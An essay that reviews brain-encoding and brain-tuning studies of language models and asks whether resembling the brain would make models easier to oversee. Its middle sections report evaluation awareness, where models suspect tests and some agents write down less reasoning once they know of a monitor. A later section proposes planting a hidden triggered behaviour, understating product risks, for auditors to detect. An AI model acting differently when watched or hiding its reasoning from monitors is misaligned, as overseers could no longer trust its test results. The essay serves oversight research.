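Many of the brain results come from GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The MEG study by Raugel and colleagues used models with up to 70 billion, and the dialogue study used chat models. But researchers normally give the model a transcript and record its activity as it reads, with at most about a thousand words of context.

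Developers now deploy models as agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision. AISI's tests included reasoning texts tens of thousands of words long. An agent chooses actions, receives the results and adjusts its plan, and another model may monitor it as it works. Neither a person listening to a podcast nor GPT-2 XL processing the transcript does anything like this.

The brain results give little reason to assume that the match grows to cover these new abilities. When AlKhamissi and colleagues held the number of values per model constant, the average match declined as models grew from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. Mischler and colleagues found a better match in more capable models, but they measured capability with tests of reading comprehension and common sense, which don't require a model to pursue a goal over many steps.

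Most neuroscientists lack the access needed to check this directly. An encoding model requires a language model's internal activity, which the developers of models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 do not make public.

### A model that suspects a test

Some concepts that matter to overseers are missing from the brain data, such as awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as an AI system's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. The system may mention this in its output, or the recognition may be visible only in its internal activity. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't, which would make its test results misleading.

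In one of the tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网科技 adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, and that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once they knew about a monitor. In the technical report on AISI's tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

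AISI was testing the model, so the model was right to consider the possibility of a test. The 96% does not mean that it behaved well only because of this suspicion. To know whether the suspicion matters, an overseer would have to know how often it arises in ordinary use and how it changes what the model does.

Recordings of story listening cannot help with either question. People in a scanner know throughout that they are taking part in an experiment, and a regression gives no weight to a feature that stays constant. A story can contain a test or a deception. In one of the chapters that Zhou and colleagues' participants read, Malfoy challenges Harry to a duel that he does not plan to attend. A reader's brain presumably represents this trick in some form, and a model feature that tracks it might help to predict the recordings. But that feature would represent Malfoy's deception, and a model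 can represent a character's deception without deceiving anyone, just as a reader can. The recordings cannot show whether the model uses the same feature when it misleads a user.

Anthropic has looked for evaluation awareness in its models directly. cheema describes how an investigator with interpretability tools examines what is active inside the model during an automated audit, and a judge then scores how clearly evaluation awareness is connected to a concrete choice. The score was high enough to indicate a connection in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages are not comparable with AISI's 96%, which came from a different test and counted every case in which the model considered the possibility that it was being evaluated.

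The method finds a concept in the model, describes it and connects it to behaviour without brain data, but it is far from complete. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, or in which direction. An overseer would need that estimate to predict what the model will do when it does not suspect a test.

### Could general concepts be enough?

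A defender of the match could answer that a model might build the concepts that worry overseers from general ones it shares with people. "I am being evaluated", for example, combines a person who is watching, what that person wants, and what will follow from one's answer, so a listener's brain need not contain it as a ready-made unit. Features for people, emotions and relationships are among those that best predict brain activity, and the dialogue study adds communicative purposes. If the model does build on such concepts, the shared features would be a good place to start looking.

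Some evidence from outside the language network supports this. EPFL's *New preprint* (2025), an announcement from the Swiss university where AlKhamissi is a doctoral student, reports that researchers analysed 18 language models and found units that mirror the brain's language, theory-of-mind and multiple-demand networks. They used a method from neuroscience that locates a network by finding the places that respond more to one kind of material than to another. The shared features that Lepori and colleagues found near the temporo-parietal junction are also consistent with this. Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuning suggests that the match can include social knowledge when a model has more of it.

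The reply plausibly explains where such concepts come from, but an overseer has to detect the combination, and its parts are also active in harmless text. Features for people and emotions will respond to a novel, a letter of condolence and a fraudulent appeal for money. They may hardly respond when a model falsifies sales figures, because the text isn't about people or feelings. A unit that responds to stories about false beliefs has the same limitation until someone shows that it is also active when the model creates a false belief in a user.

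Researchers could test this by checking whether a model's general features differ between cases where it misleads a user and cases where it answers honestly on the same subject. Brain recordings would only help them decide which features to try first.

The recordings could contribute more if people in the scanner did something similar to what overseers fear from models. Participants could play a game in which they sometimes bluff, with a separate brain measurement for each move, while a language model plays the same game. This would produce the kind of dataset that AlKhamissi and colleagues want for reasoning, but for deception. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a player who bluffs with the experimenter's permission may not be in the same state as someone with a real reason to avoid being caught.

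## What happens when the match is strengthened or removed

Even if brain-like models were easier to interpret, the resemblance might not be the reason, because better training could produce both. Some researchers have therefore trained models to predict brain activity better or worse than before, then looked at what else changed.

### Brain-tuning

An ordinary encoding study leaves the language model unchanged. In brain-tuning, researchers use the prediction errors to adjust it. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, did this with three speech models, which take in sound instead of text: Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the part of OpenAI's Whisper that processes audio. Each has 12 layers and about 90 million parameters. The brain data came from eight people who each heard 27 stories, or 6.4 hours of speech, in an fMRI scanner.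 For each person, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model:

1. They played the model 16 seconds of a story and averaged its output.
2. An added linear layer turned this average into a prediction for every voxel that responded reliably, between 30,000 and 50,000 per person.
3. They calculated the squared difference between the predicted and recorded activity.
4. They adjusted the added layer and the model's own 12 layers slightly to reduce this error, then moved on to the next stretch of speech.

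They trained on 24 stories, used two more to decide when to stop, and kept the last one for testing. To measure the result, they fitted a new encoding model to the tuned model's embeddings.

Any further training can change a model, so the team also trained several control models. Some learned to predict the same recordings with blocks out of order. Others learned to predict the embeddings of a larger speech model or a text model, or just continued training on the story audio.

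Brain-tuning raised the scores of Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT by 30% in "late language regions", which include the inferior frontal gyrus and parts of the temporal lobe. It had no significant effect on Whisper's score there, or on any model's score in primary auditory cortex. Training on misordered recordings or on the larger speech model lowered the scores, so the gain depended on pairing each sound with the right brain response.

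The tuned models also did better on every language task except recognising emotions. Moussa and colleagues describe this as better semantic understanding. That description is generous, because the largest gains were in identifying speech sounds and in telling apart three types of sentence that differ in their phonetic design, and neither task obviously requires knowing what a sentence means. The team treats these tasks as semantic partly because training on a text model's embeddings also improved performance on them. Better evidence of semantic understanding is that the late layers began to place words closer to words with related meanings, relative to words that only sound similar.

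### Strengthening the hierarchy

The same approach can strengthen the hierarchy match. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) compared the layers of Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT before and after tuning. In the original models, the same layer best predicted both primary auditory cortex and the late language regions. After tuning, the last layers best predicted the late language regions, while auditory cortex still matched the early and middle layers.

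The method explains part of this change. The added layer reads the model's final output, and most of the voxels it predicts lie in late language regions, so training pushes the last layers towards those regions. But simple classifiers showed a similar order across layers in unrelated speech recordings. Early layers were best for predicting the frequencies in a sound, and late layers for predicting speech sounds and sentence types. The order for recognising single words did not change.

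This comparison used only the original models, without the misordered recordings or other controls. The last layers of Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT normally help fill in missing stretches of sound, and other kinds of further training might also have freed them for more general use.

Later studies found that the gains carry over to new people. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained one model on three people's recordings together. Brain scores rose by up to 50%, and the researchers needed only a fifth as much data from a new person to match the original model's score. In *Fine-tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG*, Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026) tuned a speech model on fMRI, which slightly improved its predictions for the ECoG patients who had listened to the podcast.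 The power of the prediction error fell by about 1.2% for the slowest changes in the signal and 0.6% for faster ones. *RABBiT* (2026) uses brain-tuning to predict a person's responses with few or no recordings from that person.

*Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models* (Negi, Oota and colleagues, 2025) studied tuning text models on brain data from bilingual people.

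### Models as laboratory animals

Toneva, a co-author of several of these studies, sees brain-tuned models as model organisms, like the fruit flies that biologists study to understand other species. Toneva (2026) argues in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* that a language model is more like an animal than a scientific theory, because nobody designed its inner workings to test an idea about the brain. Researchers must therefore first find out what the model computes. They can then alter a part of it and see whether its match with the brain changes.

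Her example is a text model that predicts activity in auditory cortex although it has never received any sound. Longer written words tend to have more speech sounds, so the model can predict this activity from word length alone. When her group disrupted the model's information about word length, it could no longer predict the activity.

This is a good case for brain-tuning as a tool for neuroscience, but it offers less to overseers. Toneva writes that researchers need interpretability tools before they can use a model this way, so her programme requires a readable model, which brain-tuning does not provide. She also reports that tuned models pick up features of speech that nobody has identified yet. Neuroscientists may learn from these features, but for overseers they are another part of the model that lacks a description.

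Training on language tasks can also change the match. *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment* (2022) reports higher brain scores in four models, although three of them did not get better at predicting words. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) reports that models specialised in one kind of cognition better fit the brain systems responsible for it. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out written requests, has had mixed results. López-Cardona and colleagues cite one comparison of 25 models in which it raised the match by 6% on average. They also cite another in which it made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for model size.

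So training a model for either language tasks or brain scores can improve its results on the other. Both gains could come from the model learning richer features of language. Researchers can test whether a model needs the match by trying to remove it.

### Training models to predict the brain badly

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) did this with small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama. They used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a *Harry Potter* chapter and six people reading stories from the storytelling programme Moth Radio Hour.

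They added a linear layer that learns to predict brain activity from the model's last layer. Normally, training would then adjust the rest of the model to make this prediction easier. Merlin and Toneva reversed the sign of that adjustment, so the model changed in whatever way made the prediction harder. At the same time, they kept training the model to predict words. The total loss was

L = 0.1 × L_words + 10 × L_brain

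where L_words measures errors in predicting words and L_brain is the negative squared correlation between predicted and recorded activity.

The comparison models went through the same training, including the reversal, but with the brain images in random order. The researchers compared a pair only if the two models did not differ significantly in predicting words and the "misaligned" model had a significantly lower brain score.

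They then tested both models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, word forms, meaning, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. Each test measured how well a classifier could recover a property from the model's embeddings, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. They counted a model as better on a test only if its advantage was statistically significant.

| Model and text | Did the misaligned model do worse overall? | Areas with a significant drop | Did brain-tuning beat the original model overall? |
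|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | yes | all five | no |
| BERT, Moth | yes | grammar, meaning | yes |
| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | borderline (p = 0.055) | none | no |
| GPT-2, Moth | no consistent effect | none | yes |
| Llama, *Harry Potter* | yes | grammar, meaning | yes |
| Llama, Moth | yes | grammar, word forms | yes |

The misaligned models did significantly worse overall when averaged over the six combinations, though not in any single area. The result for GPT-2 on the Moth stories may be weak because the intervention was weak, since the brain score fell significantly for only three of the six readers.

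Merlin and Toneva also brain-tuned the same models. The brain-tuned versions beat the comparison models in all six combinations, but this test was unfair because only the comparison models had gone through the reversed training. An engineer would care more about the last column of the table, where brain-tuning helped in four of six cases.

### What else the training may have damaged

The drop in performance after the match is removed shows that brain activity and the tests depend on some of the same information. It does not show that a model needs to resemble a brain, although the researchers conclude that the match is important for linguistic competence. Suppose a brain area responds more strongly to plurals. Making its response unpredictable from the model requires removing or disguising the model's information about plurals, and a classifier that looks for plurals will then fail. The classifier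 would also fail if an engineer removed that information directly, without any brain data.

The comparison models do not rule this out. Brain images in random order have no consistent relation to the text, so the model has little specific information to remove. A better control would apply the reversed training to a target that is rich in linguistic information but does not come from a brain, such as another model's embeddings. Moussa and colleagues included this kind of target in their brain-tuning study.

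The misaligned models may also have kept the information in a different form. The added layer is linear, so it can only use weighted sums of the numbers in an embedding. Suppose a model stores two numbers, u and v, each equal to 1 or −1 equally often, and gives them the same sign for plurals and opposite signs for singulars. Then u × v is 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars, but no weighted sum of u and v can tell the two apart, so a linear layer would miss the information. This would help explain how the models could still predict words. However, the researchers tested word prediction only on held-out parts of the same texts, and the lack of a significant difference in a small sample does not show that the two models were equally good.

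If the information is disguised, the result is more relevant to oversight, because a simple classifier would have more trouble finding properties that people can name in the models with lower brain scores. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to linking the match with readability.

This is still some way from showing that model concepts are easier to oversee. Like the brain score, a linear classifier is unaffected by a rotation that makes the individual features unreadable. Someone also has to supply labelled examples of each property, and none of the properties concern a model's goals.

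### Brain signals from reasoning and moral judgement

Brain areas outside the language network might be more useful to overseers. *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026) used fMRI recordings of ten people solving 70 logic problems with invented words. Each problem was about either membership in categories or orderings, such as who is taller than whom.

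Across all the problems, ten language models reached about 76% of the noise ceiling in brain areas associated with deduction. Within either of the two types of problem, they reached only about 27%, so much of the higher score comes from distinguishing the types. Xiao and colleagues call these figures shares of the explainable variance, but they calculated them by dividing one correlation by another. The shares of variance would be the squares of these figures, about 58% and 7%.

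They then used the brain data to change the models. They fitted a ridge regression, W, that predicts the brain response y from the model's embedding x. For a problem that the model got wrong and a person got right, they calculated how to change x to make the predicted response more like the recorded one. If a simple dot product measures the similarity, the direction of this change is

g = Wᵀy = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Yy

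Here each row of X and Y holds the embedding and brain response, respectively, for one problem used to fit the regression. The term Yy measures how closely the response to this problem resembles the response to each of the others. So g is a mixture of the model's existing embeddings, in proportions determined by the brain data. The other similarity measures the team used also give mixtures of the model's own embeddings.

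In six models, changing the embeddings in this way corrected every wrong answer, but the test was lenient. The only possible answers were "true" and "false", so any change that flipped a wrong answer corrected it. The procedure stopped as soon as the answer was right, and a correction counted if data from any one of the ten people produced it. When the team applied the procedure to answers that were already right, up to 38% of them became wrong, depending on the size of the change. Still, when the changes had to be small, real brain data corrected more answers than random data did.

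Fine-tuning gives better evidence because the test problems were new. Adding brain guidance to ordinary training on the right answers raised accuracy by 2.2% on average across ten models. The paper's headline gain of 13% comes from comparing the best of five runs for one model on one kind of problem. Guidance from random data also helped, though significantly less.

The brain data might also have contained information about the correct answers. People responded by pressing one of two buttons, and the selected areas include part of the precentral gyrus, which controls movement, so the recordings could contain traces of which button a person pressed. However, when the researchers replaced the brain data with the correct labels, the results were no better than with random data, which counts against this explanation.

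The standard brain score did not consistently rise after the fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues explain that they corrected individual errors instead of maximising the overall match, and that people make mistakes too. Their result suggests brain data can be a useful training signal, but it does not show that a closer match improves reasoning.

Only one of these experiments tried to give a model something close to human values through brain data, and it was less successful. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT and two related models on fMRI recordings of people making moral judgements, on written ethical questions, or on both. Brain scores did not significantly improve, and López-Cardona and colleagues add that task performance did not consistently improve either. These are small, old models, so newer ones may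 respond differently.

### Nobody has tested the overseer

These studies measured brain scores, task performance, and how well classifiers could recover known properties. Merlin and Toneva mention the hope that brain-like models might be safer and more trustworthy, citing the NeuroAI roadmap, but they tested only linguistic ability. No study found so far has measured whether people describe a brain-tuned model's features more accurately or catch its unwanted behaviour more often.

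*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to testing whether a closer match to the brain makes a model's parts easier to read. It divides a model into functional parts, describes them and links them to the model's failures. It also uses these parts to predict fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, and they predict the recordings better than standard language features do. But it does not test whether a closer match changes how easy the parts are to read.

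### An experiment that would decide the matter

To test this, researchers would need equally capable models that differ in how closely they match the brain. They could train four versions of one open text model.

| Version | Learns to predict | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-tuned | brain recordings of people hearing stories | the version under test |
| Misordered | the same recordings in the wrong order | shows the effect of extra training on a noisy target |
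| Model-tuned | another language model's embeddings, with enough added noise to be as hard to predict as the recordings | shows the effect of any target that is rich in language |
| Text only | the next word in the same stories | shows the effect of the stories themselves |

Each version would need many copies, trained on different people's recordings or from different random starting points. The researchers would first use contiguous splits to check that the brain-tuned copies predict new listeners' brain recordings better, because brain-tuning doesn't always work well on text models. In Merlin and Toneva's study, brain-tuned GPT-2 had a significantly higher brain score than the comparison model for only two of the eight *Harry Potter* readers. The versions would also have to perform equally well on a range of tasks, within a margin set in advance.

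The researchers would then plant an unwanted behaviour in half of the copies of each version. For example, a model might understate a product's risks whenever the user says they work for its manufacturer. The other half would get an equal amount of harmless training, so an overseer who always reported a problem would be wrong half the time. The planted behaviour would have to occur equally often in all four versions.

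People who do not know which version they are looking at would do three things:

- **Describe features.** One group describes SAE features from examples of both weak and strong activity, and another group tries out the descriptions on new sentences, as in the proposed test of Lepori and colleagues' features. The features should again be equally general in every version.
- **Predict behaviour.** People use the descriptions to predict what the model will do with new inputs. These should include unfamiliar subjects and cases where the model would gain from hiding something, as the hardest of the four tests for oversight requires.
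- **Find the planted behaviour.** Within a fixed time, people decide whether a model has an unwanted behaviour and, if so, what triggers it. A separate group tries to do this from the model's answers alone, to show whether looking inside helps at all.

The study would need to be fairly large. Suppose people find the planted behaviour in 50% of the control models and 75% of the brain-tuned ones. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 58 independent audits per version. But audits of the same copy are not independent. If five people audit each copy and their results have a correlation of 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, to about 81. The study would then need 17 copies of each version with the planted behaviour and 17 of each without it.

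The hopeful view would gain strong support if, compared with all three controls, people both described the brain-tuned models more accurately and found the planted behaviour in them more often. The support would be stronger if the advantage also grew with the brain score and appeared in a second family of models.

Several results would count against the hopeful view. If the model-tuned version did as well as the brain-tuned one, the benefit would come from a rich training target, and engineers could get it without brain scans. If people described features better but did not find the planted behaviour more often, brain-tuning would help them read the model's language processing but not detect what overseers are looking for. Finding no difference would count against the hopeful view only if the study were precise enough to rule out a useful benefit, such as ten percentage points. The researchers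 should also record how confident people are, because brain-tuning would be harmful if it made descriptions more convincing without making them more accurate.
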